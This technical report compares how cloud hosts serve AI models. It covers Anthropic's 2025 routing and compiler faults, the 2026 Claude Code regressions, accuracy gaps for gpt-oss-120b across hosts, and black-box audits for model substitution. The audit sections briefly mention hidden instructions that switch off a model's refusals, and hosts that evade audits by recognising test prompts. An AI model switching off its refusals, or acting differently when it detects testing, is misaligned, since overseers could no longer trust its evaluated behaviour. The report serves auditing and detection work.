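Google made the chip and the compiler and also hosted Claude on Vertex AI, but the compiler fault did not affect that platform. The bad answers came from Anthropic's own service, which used Google as a supplier. CoSAI's later matrix makes the cloud provider accountable for compute infrastructure, which would arguably make Google accountable for the compiler, but Anthropic received the complaints.

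InfoQ also reports that Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether supporting three kinds of chip was worth the drawbacks for Anthropic's development speed and its customers. It means more software to test, but a fault in Google's TPU compiler cannot affect requests that run on Amazon's or Nvidia's chips.

Other chip makers' compilers have faults too. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes using AI agents to build a program that tested Nvidia's low-level compiler with random code. In three days it found 40 programs that the compiler translated wrongly. A week later the count was about 80, though some probably had the same underlying cause. The same approach found faults in AMD's compiler at roughly the same rate. AMD's compiler is open source, so Lebar could apply fixes immediately, while users of Nvidia's closed compiler have to wait for Nvidia.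 Lebar did not show that any of these faults had spoiled a model's answers, but the experiment suggests that chip makers and large developers can now search for such faults much more cheaply than in 2025.

### Why testing missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and deployed changes to small "canary" groups before releasing them more widely. These checks didn't catch the degradation that users were reporting, which Anthropic blames partly on noisy evaluations.

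**Illustration.** Suppose that Claude normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and that misrouted requests lose 10 percentage points. Anthropic has not published the actual loss, so the 10 points are an assumption. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points, from 80 to 79.92 percent. The number of answers needed from each of the two versions under comparison (each "arm" of the test) is approximately

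n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the normal accuracy, 0.8, and *d* is the drop in accuracy, 0.0008. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Each arm therefore needs about 3.9 million answers.

| Share of requests misrouted | Fall in average accuracy | Trials needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
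| 16% (Anthropic's service, worst hour) | 1.6 points | 9,800 |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's service, at first) | 0.08 points | 3.9 million |
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | 0.018 points | 77 million |
| 0.0004% (Vertex AI, upper limit) | 0.00004 points | 16 trillion |

If misrouted answers scored 20 points lower, each test would need only a quarter as many trials. Asking both versions the same questions would also reduce the noise. Even so, a benchmark of a few thousand questions had little chance of detecting the original 0.8 percent rate of misrouting, and the rate peaked at 16 percent for only one hour.

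Testing each group of servers separately makes the problem much easier. Comparing the long-context servers with the ordinary ones would show the full 10-point difference, and detecting a difference that large takes fewer than 300 short questions per group. Only a company that controls the routing can run this test, because a customer has to take whichever server the host assigns.

Anthropic has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it has developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. Testing in production matters because routing errors occur only there, and a test that sends questions straight to a healthy server bypasses the faulty router. Anthropic says its improvements will cover all the platforms where it serves Claude, but it does not explain how this will work on Bedrock. Anthropic could send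 test questions as an ordinary customer, without access to AWS's machines. AWS could do better by testing each group of servers and sharing the scores with Anthropic, which would not expose customer data.

More test questions would not have solved everything, because many benchmarks grade only the final answer and so miss mistakes that Claude recovers from. If a stray Thai word appears halfway through a correct solution, or Claude notices a bad step and corrects it, the reply can still get full marks, even though a person reading it would see that something was wrong.

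The complaints were hard to investigate because Anthropic's privacy controls often kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. AWS had a similar problem. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock generally does not store prompts or replies, so AWS normally has no bad answers to search after a complaint.

The faults overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose. Different users saw different symptoms, and many saw none. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change made that day. Anthropic says detailed user reports helped it isolate the faults.

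### What the hosts told their customers

Anthropic announced the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 problems on its status page on September 9, five weeks after the routing error began. The incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Anthropic's website, developer console, API and Claude Code as affected. It does not list Bedrock or Vertex AI, although Bedrock had not yet received its fix. A Bedrock customer who read the page would have had little reason to suspect a problem before Anthropic published its full account eight days later.

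Neither AWS nor Google appears to have published its own account of the fault. AWS may have notified affected customers privately, for instance through its health dashboard. On September 3, the day before Anthropic began deploying the routing fix, AWS did publicly announce, in *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), that customers could have their requests processed in any supported commercial region.

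Google had a good reason not to issue a warning, since fewer than four requests in a million were misrouted on its platform. AWS's case is weaker because, at 0.18 percent, a large customer could have received hundreds of affected answers a day, and sticky routing could have concentrated them in a few conversations. Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's logs, so its figure for Bedrock probably relied on data from AWS. If so, AWS knew enough to warn its customers, though it is possible that it did not know.

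Hosts do announce visible failures of other companies' models. IsDown's *Outage in Google Cloud* (2024), a copy of a notice from Google, describes about 16 hours of increased 500 errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus in one American region in August 2024. Anthropic's own notices can blur the difference between errors and bad answers. Its *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from November 27, reports only "elevated errors", despite the title. Customers need notices that address quality separately to know whether the answers got worse.

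### The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

Users complained about Claude's quality again in March and April 2026, but the causes were in Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork (an office assistant) and a kit for building agents. The API and the servers that run the model worked normally, so companies that called Claude from their own software were unaffected.

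On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it answers, and Anthropic lowered it to shorten delays that could make the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster replies. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. Anthropic maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the model itself had not changed, but the company had knowingly chosen a default that gave somewhat worse answers.

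On March 26, Anthropic introduced a feature meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices and repeated itself. The error had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test. Two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

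Finally, on April 16, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no problem, but had left out a test that showed a 3 percent drop when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Sample size was a much smaller obstacle here than in 2025. By the formula above, detecting a 3-point fall from 80 percent takes about 2,800 trials per arm, which is feasible for a large developer.

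Cloud providers could have done little about these faults. Someone using Claude Code with a model on Bedrock could have been affected, because the program would have sent its altered settings and instructions to AWS. But AWS would have received valid requests and answered them correctly. Anthropic controlled the product, the tests and the fixes, so it was clearly responsible.

Customers had better evidence this time, because Claude Code leaves session files that they can analyse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 of these files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had started editing code first instead of researching the problem first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's explanation did not confirm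 every claim in the audit, but the symptoms closely matched the three changes. On April 23, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, compensation that its account of the 2025 faults does not mention.

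## One open-weight model on many hosts: gpt-oss-120b

Customers who suspected in 2025 that Claude had got worse could not compare it with a copy known to work properly. Open-weight models make that comparison possible. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, 2025, and Amazon offered it the same day. Google Cloud's *OpenAI gpt-oss 120B* gives August 13 as the model's release date on Google Cloud. Microsoft and many smaller hosts also sold the model. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an adjustable reasoning effort, the kind of setting that Anthropic later lowered in Claude Code. Amazon advertised the model's three effort levels (low, medium and high).

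### The August 2025 comparison

Within days, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and the services that sell them, ran the same tests on each host's endpoint. It ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 16 times, and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. It also used IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Repeating a test reduces the variation in scores that sampling causes. If a model gets 80 percent of GPQA Diamond right, a single run has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and averaging 16 runs reduces it to about 0.7.

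*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the AIME results. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3 percent, or 28 of the 30 problems. Amazon's median was 83.3 percent (25 problems) and Microsoft's was 80 percent (24 problems). Google was not yet in the comparison. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon trailed the best host by 6.3 points on GPQA Diamond, 10 on AIME and 4.9 on IFBench, with a different host leading each test.

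Microsoft quickly found the fault in its service. Lucas Pickup, who works on Azure, explained that the service had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft updated all its servers for the model, and by August 20 its median score had risen to 93.3 percent. Google entered the comparison at 83.3 percent, and Amazon fell to 80 percent, a difference of one problem.

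Neither AWS nor Google appears to have explained its score, but a later finding may help explain Amazon's. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, found that gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch AI had called Bedrock through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, and the correct effort setting was not reaching Bedrock. The fault may therefore have been OpenRouter's, and it explains the August scores only if Artificial Analysis's requests lost the setting too.

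On Google's platform, the reasoning-effort setting had an effect by November 2025. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a customer described sending the same question at low and high effort. The first reply contained one short sentence of reasoning and the second several paragraphs. Google's usage data reported zero reasoning tokens both times, which would have misled a customer who relied on that figure to tell whether the model was reasoning.

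### Whether the gaps closed

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host's version of the model with a reference copy that the company runs itself. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the index gives equal weight to three tests: 500 tasks that require calling software tools, 250 hard academic questions, and 25 questions about long documents. A host that matches the reference copy scores 100 percent.

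The table combines the AIME medians with two editions of the index. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' Chinese-language page for the model, and the October figures from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

| Host | AIME, first results (2025) | AIME, August 20, 2025 | Index, September 2026 | Index, October 2026 | Failed requests, October 2026 |
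|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3% | 80.0% | 101% | 104% | 3.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 93% | 97% | 0.8% |
| Google Vertex AI | Not tested | 83.3% | 72% | 78% | 0.0% |
| Best host | 93.3% | 93.3% | 101% | 104% | 0.0% |

Amazon's gap has closed and Microsoft's nearly has, but Google's has not. The comparison over time is rough because the index uses different tests from those of 2025. The rise between September and October is also weak evidence that the hosts improved, because Artificial Analysis had corrected two answer keys and increased the number of repeats for the long-document test, and nearly every host's score went up. A score above 100 percent can result from chance or from a host's tool-calling software suiting the test better than the reference copy's does.

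Google failed almost no requests but had the lowest accuracy of the 15 hosts. DeepInfra failed 31.6 percent of requests but reached 98 percent of the reference accuracy. An uptime ranking would put Google above DeepInfra, which is the wrong order for a customer who cares about accurate answers. Amazon's 3.4 percent failure rate does not measure downtime under its SLA, because Artificial Analysis also counts rate limits and timeouts as failures, while AWS counts only 500 errors.

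Google has not explained its low score. Artificial Analysis found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, against 37 percent for the reference. A host that scored 22 percent there and matched the reference on the other two tests would get about 86.5 percent on the index. Unless Google scored below 22 percent on tool calls, it must also have lost accuracy on hard reasoning, long documents or both.

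### Why the same weights give different answers

Quantization is probably a smaller problem for gpt-oss-120b than for most models, though users often suspect it first. OpenAI published most of the weights only in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor, and Microsoft's *gpt-oss-120b* notes that OpenAI trained the model with it. A host therefore has little to gain from rounding those weights further, but it can still round the remaining weights or the stored state of the conversation. CompactifAI, by contrast, sells heavily compressed models and scored 36.7 percent on AIME in the 2025 comparison. Compression on that scale may also count as modifying the model under EU law. A customer cannot recognize quantization from a single answer and has to ask the host or run a benchmark.

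Microsoft's case shows that old serving software can do as much damage. This is especially a risk in the first weeks after a model's release. Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Customers rarely know which version of vLLM a host runs, but they can reduce this risk by waiting before they move an important application to a new model.

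A wrong chat template is harder to spot. The template converts a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that a model reads, adding special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM. For security reasons, vLLM passed only the settings that the template's code explicitly declared, so it dropped the one that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. As a result, Kimi K2 often continued the user's text instead of answering it. vLLM also converted empty messages into a different data type, which the template printed into the prompt as a raw data structure. Only 218 of more than 1,200 expected tool calls succeeded. After fixes to the template, the number rose to about 1,000.

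A template fault may appear to customers as odd behaviour. In *The curious case of Bedrock's GPT deployment*, the blogger andersonbcdefg describes trying gpt-oss in Bedrock's online playground and getting replies in the voice of a "humble farmer" and a conspiracy theorist. The best guess among the blogger's contacts was that AWS had supplied no system message, the opening instructions the model expects, and that the model had made up its own. AWS has not confirmed this.

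Ignored parameters are the easiest fault for a customer to test for. A customer who sent a few hard problems at low and high effort and compared the length of the reasoning would have found Microsoft's error in minutes. But a host that ignores a parameter still accepts the request and returns a normal reply, so nothing prompts the customer to check.

A host may truncate a long input to fit a smaller context window, or stop the output before the model has finished reasoning. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs a limit of more than 32,000 output tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and that some hosts set lower limits than they advertised. AWS's *gpt-oss-120b* lists a maximum of 16,000 output tokens. Bedrock nevertheless matches the reference copy in the index, so the limit may not apply to all of its interfaces, or few of the index's questions may reach it. Customers can usually tell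 when an output has been cut short, because the reply breaks off or includes a code giving the reason it stopped, but a silently shortened input is much harder to notice.

Tool calls also depend on a parser, which extracts the model's instructions from its text. In a post on AWS's community forum, *ConverseStream returns garbled/truncated tool input JSON*, a customer reported that streamed tool calls from gpt-oss-120b had stopped working on April 13, 2026, though the customer's code had not changed. Asked for the weather in New York, the model called the right tool, but the streaming interface returned fragments such as a lone quotation mark in place of the city. The same request worked without streaming, and another model worked both ways. A second customer reported the same problem. The fault made applications fail visibly, so customers could diagnose it themselves. A single score per host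 can miss a fault like this, because Bedrock offers the model through four interfaces and a fault can affect just one of them.

### Moonshot's checks on hosts of its Kimi models

Moonshot AI sells access to its open-weight Kimi models and also lets others host them. After complaints about tool calls, it began testing the other hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service.

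The first measure is whether the host's copy calls a tool in the same situations. *Precision* is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *recall* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The verifier combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The repaired vLLM set-up, for example, had a precision of 81.96 percent and a recall of 85.24 percent, for an F1 of 83.57 percent. A perfect score is unrealistic. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly with the Kimi K2 Thinking model, its score averaged only 76 percent, so Moonshot accepts anything above 73 percent for that model.

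The second measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. In the tests of Kimi K2 Thinking on November 15, 2025, Moonshot and the host Fireworks scored 100 percent. Google's platform called tools at acceptable moments, but only 1,668 of its 1,945 calls (85.76 percent) were valid, so about one in seven would have failed. Moonshot reached Google through OpenRouter, which could have added errors.

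Standard vLLM scored 87.22 percent, close to Google's score, which suggests that Google may have been missing a component rather than making an unusual mistake. Moonshot's own service has an "Enforcer", which prevents the model from producing a call that does not fit the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent, and Moonshot advises hosts to add one. The second measure therefore partly tests whether a host has rebuilt something that Moonshot did not release with the weights. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, although it has published half of its test questions and the code to run them.

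Moonshot replaced this verifier with a broader one in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six tests, including image reading, long mathematical answers and programming. The first checks the host's settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that this test sends values that Kimi should not run with and fails a host that silently accepts them. A full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is cheap for a cloud provider but not for most customers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and plans a public leaderboard.

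### Context length, speed and price

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines differences between hosts that accuracy tests don't measure. Its data, from October to December 2025, come from AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes customers' requests among them. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, offering models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. About 89 percent of the requests came from within China, so the results are weaker evidence about Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

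Listed prices for popular models were mostly within 5 percent of the developer's own, but speed varied widely. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of requests, and others to nearly 5 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts gave about 90 percent more tokens per second than using DeepSeek directly. Despite the similar list prices, about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan through AI Ping's routing, compared with 7,355 yuan at the official price.

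Context length also differed between hosts of the same model. Li and colleagues treat it as a requirement rather than a measure of quality, because a host whose context window is too short for a customer's documents is useless to that customer, however fast or cheap it is. They also found that some hosts returned the success code 200 with an empty reply or an error message, which an SLA like AWS's would not count as a failure.

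Several of the study's authors work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe routing is worthwhile. The study also did not check whether the cheaper and faster hosts gave equally good answers, or whether each host served the model it named. The second check requires separate statistical tests.

### The host's configuration and the developer's instructions

The case against the hosts is that they chose the software, the limits and the parsers, and nobody else could change them. They also had help from OpenAI, which published *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) six days after the release. The guide includes a quick test of tool calls and scripts for running AIME at high reasoning effort. OpenAI had also released two reference implementations and checked vLLM's. Microsoft could have run the AIME script on Azure and seen the low score before Artificial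 Analysis did.

But six days is a long time when hosts start selling a model on the day it is released. Existing software had to be adapted to the model's new conversation format and its number format. The model also needed its earlier reasoning returned to it after each tool call, which both the host and the customer's program had to support. *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* (Liang, 2025) reports that by August 7, OpenAI's Romain Huet had acknowledged that correctness varied somewhat between hosts.

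Moonshot's part in the Kimi K2 failures was larger. It fixed the two template faults by changing its own files, and its service had been correcting the labels of earlier tool calls, which other hosts did not know they needed to do. Moonshot now accepts some of this responsibility, writing that its models are open and "the knowledge to run them correctly must be too." According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3 replaces the usual text template with a program that builds the prompt with the exact markers.

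It would be reasonable to hold the developer responsible for faults caused by missing or unclear instructions, and the host responsible once a public test exists that would catch the fault. By that standard, Moonshot was mainly responsible for the early Kimi K2 failures, and Microsoft was responsible for the ignored effort setting at least from August 11. Google is responsible for explaining its remaining gap. Artificial Analysis has published the software version, number formats and main launch settings of its reference copy, so Google could run the same configuration next to its own and find where the answers differ.

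## Testing from outside whether a host serves the model it names

A benchmark can show that one host's answers are worse than another's, but not whether a host runs the model that customers pay for. A host could save money by answering with a smaller model, an older version or a heavily quantized copy while charging for the original. Researchers call this model substitution. Customers see only the text of the answers, so an auditor has to collect many of them and judge whether the named model could plausibly have produced them. This is difficult because hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where sampling involves no chance.

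### Why identical requests get different answers

Chips store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

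A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it produces, and the order of addition depends on the batch size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores has whole sums to calculate. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the rounding. Batch size varies with other customers' traffic, so that traffic can change a customer's answer.

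Rounding rarely matters when one token is far more probable than the rest. But when the top two are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model outputs, even at temperature zero, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

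The lab then rewrote the operations that add numbers so that they use the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slows serving, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a version built into SGLang, another open-source serving program. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A host that charges by the token has little reason to slow down all its traffic, but it could offer the mode as an option for audits.

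### How often four commercial services repeated themselves

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured this instability on commercial services. They preregistered the study, fixing its design and the rules for interpreting the results before collecting the data. They sent the same 100 requests to models from DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen five times a day on two days, 4,000 calls in total. Each request was for a ranking of ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and two replies counted as agreeing only if the rankings were identical.

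The median agreement between two rounds on the same day was 0.740 for Mistral, 0.775 for Qwen, 0.850 for OpenAI and 0.879 for DeepSeek. Agreement between different days was practically the same. The measure is strict, because swapping two neighbouring solutions makes the whole ranking count as a mismatch. In a related test of Qwen's service, about 80 percent of the rankings matched exactly, but 98.6 percent of the pairwise orderings did. An auditor therefore cannot rely on exact matches, though the mismatches may not matter to most customers.

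Some services return a "system fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a reply, but it was little help. OpenAI's fingerprint had 19 different values in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85.4 percent) than replies with different ones (88.4 percent). DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed the same while about 12 percent of its rankings changed. Mistral and Qwen returned no fingerprint.

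Batching is the obvious explanation, but Zhu and Zhang do not isolate the cause. They also ran an open-weight model on their own server, using vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The share of well-formed rankings that matched fell from 98.7 percent when the server was otherwise idle to 89.3 percent when it also handled eight other streams of requests. Load alone can therefore produce about as much instability as the commercial services showed, even with software designed to prevent it. The commercial services may also have been moving requests between different deployments, and an outsider cannot tell these explanations apart.

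### Comparing two collections of answers

Since single answers vary, an auditor has to compare whole collections of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a reference copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The auditor then calculates

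D = (average similarity within the host's answers) + (average similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 20 positions on average. If a host answer and a reference answer also match at 20 positions on average, D is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 15, D is 10. To see how large D can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the reference copy and calculates D for each pair of sets. A host fails if its D is larger than 95 percent of these values.

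In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, or 250 requests to the host. The test detected quantized models, and models whose text carries a hidden statistical watermark, at a median rate of 77.4 percent. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, although closely related Llama models were harder to tell apart. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine hosts that included Amazon and Microsoft. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published.

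A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't show the cause. A host serving the model it names would also fail if it used a wrong sampling setting or a faulty chat template, like those that degraded some hosts' versions of open-weight models in 2025.

The test is also fairly easy to evade. Sending each prompt ten times makes an audit conspicuous, so a dishonest host could recognize it and use the genuine model for those requests. The host could also use a substitute model for only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when 20 percent of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, the test detected an 8-bit copy less than 20 percent of the time even when the copy produced every answer.

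### Ranking one answer against a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one request per prompt, so an auditor can use ordinary questions that do not stand out from other traffic. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the host and generates 100 more with a reference copy of the model.

The auditor then scores all 101 answers by how unexpected their tokens are. At each position, the reference model can list all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' places on those lists. The host's answer gets a rank between 0 and 1:

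r = (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 72 of 100 reference answers score lower, six score the same and U is 0.5, the rank is (72 + 0.5 × 6) / 100 = 0.75.

If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is simply one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

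ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank. The following invented example uses four prompts and two hosts.

| *i* | Even spacing | Host A's rank | Squared gap | Host B's rank | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.75 | 0.3906 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.0006 | 0.85 | 0.2256 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.90 | 0.0756 |
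| 4 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.95 | 0.0056 |

Adding 1/48 to each sum of squared gaps gives about 0.023 for Host A and 0.718 for Host B. With four prompts, an honest host would score above roughly 0.44 only 5 percent of the time, so Host B fails. Its ranks are all high, which means it keeps returning tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability.

A real audit by this method takes one request to the host for each of 100 prompts, plus 10,000 answers from the local copy. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over every possible mixture of genuine and substituted answers. The average was 39 to 64 percent for 4-bit copies of three small models, and about 86 to 90 percent for hidden instructions that switch off a model's refusals. For 8-bit copies of two of the models it was only about 5 percent, no better than the rate of false alarms. The older test did little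 better on those 8-bit copies.

The rank test is less affected by harmless formatting differences. When the researchers tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the older test flagged it every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, its flag rate fell to 21 percent. The rank test had flagged the same service only 19 percent of the time.

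A host that knew the method might still evade it by sending the genuine model any prompt likely to produce an unusual rank. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against such a host. The test also requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor cannot use it on Claude.

### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Both tests assume that the auditor knows the host's settings. But honest hosts use different temperatures and repetition penalties and add their own default instructions, often without documenting any of this. An auditor who ignores these differences will accuse honest hosts, but allowing for them may let dishonest hosts pass.

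*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studied 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, serving two open-weight models. It set each test's alarm threshold high enough to tolerate a range of legitimate settings. At those thresholds, neither the equality test nor the rank test could detect, with 200 requests, a host that replaced 10 percent of its answers with those of a closely related model.

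Their own method uses token probabilities, but the auditor calculates them on a local copy, so the host only has to return text. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which means that an unlikely token has a high surprise. Each reply gets the score

z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

A different temperature or default instruction shifts the scores of all the replies together. The auditor cancels most of this shift by finding the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. A reply from another model tends to score high even after that adjustment. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than a legitimate configuration would normally produce.

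An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, not counting two to eight minutes on one GPU. False alarms stayed below 7 percent on every honest endpoint. When 10 percent of the answers came from another model, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in the tests with default sampling settings and longer replies, it almost never detected 10 percent substitution by the previous Qwen release when those answers came from Qwen's own platform. A host that substitutes less often is harder to catch. The method does not detect mild quantization because it deliberately treats 8-bit weights as legitimate.

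Other researchers look for patterns in a model's answers. Language models are bad at choosing random numbers, for instance, and the numbers they choose most often differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such patterns to identify a model from single-token answers. This keeps each request cheap, but a host could learn to recognize such unusual questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that the prompts that reveal a copy quantized to 4 bits vary by model. One apparent sign of quantization disappeared when the researchers controlled for reply length.

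### When the host returns token probabilities

Some hosts return the probability that the model gave to each token it chose. An auditor with a reference copy of the model can run the same text through it and compare the probabilities. A reply of 200 tokens provides 200 comparisons, so this approach can need far fewer requests than tests that use only text. Cai and colleagues consider it the strongest software method and say it can reveal quantization and minor version changes.

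An auditor has to decide how large a difference in token probabilities to tolerate, because they never match exactly. When Cai and colleagues ran the same model with different serving software and on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, the probabilities differed slightly each time. A dishonest host can evade the check by withholding the probabilities or by using the genuine model whenever it suspects an audit. In March 2025, Bedrock did not return probabilities, while Google's platform returned those of the five most probable tokens.

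### The limits of black-box tests

Cai and colleagues also tried simpler checks, with poor results. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models' writing apart about 98 percent of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish models from their own 8-bit copies, accuracy was about 50 percent, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed only its family and developer, and a host can falsify even that with a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA".

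Benchmarks are not sensitive enough either. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent and did better than the original on GPQA Diamond. A dishonest host can also store the questions from well-known benchmarks and send any matching prompt to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users works reliably against a determined host.

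This conclusion applies to hosts that try to hide what they are doing. Black-box tests are still useful for checking careless hosts, which don't try to detect an auditor's questions. The known faults at large cloud providers, such as the ignored effort setting on Azure, look more like carelessness than fraud. None of the studies described here shows that Amazon, Microsoft or Google deliberately replaced one model with another.

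Even a sound audit covers only the endpoint it tested. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) compared seven chatbot systems' answers to identical questions sent through their web pages and through the closest matching APIs. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. Changing the API's instructions and settings did not reliably remove the gap, and the researchers could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of the model. A company whose staff use a chatbot while its software calls the API would have to check the two separately.

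### Trusted hardware as proof of what ran

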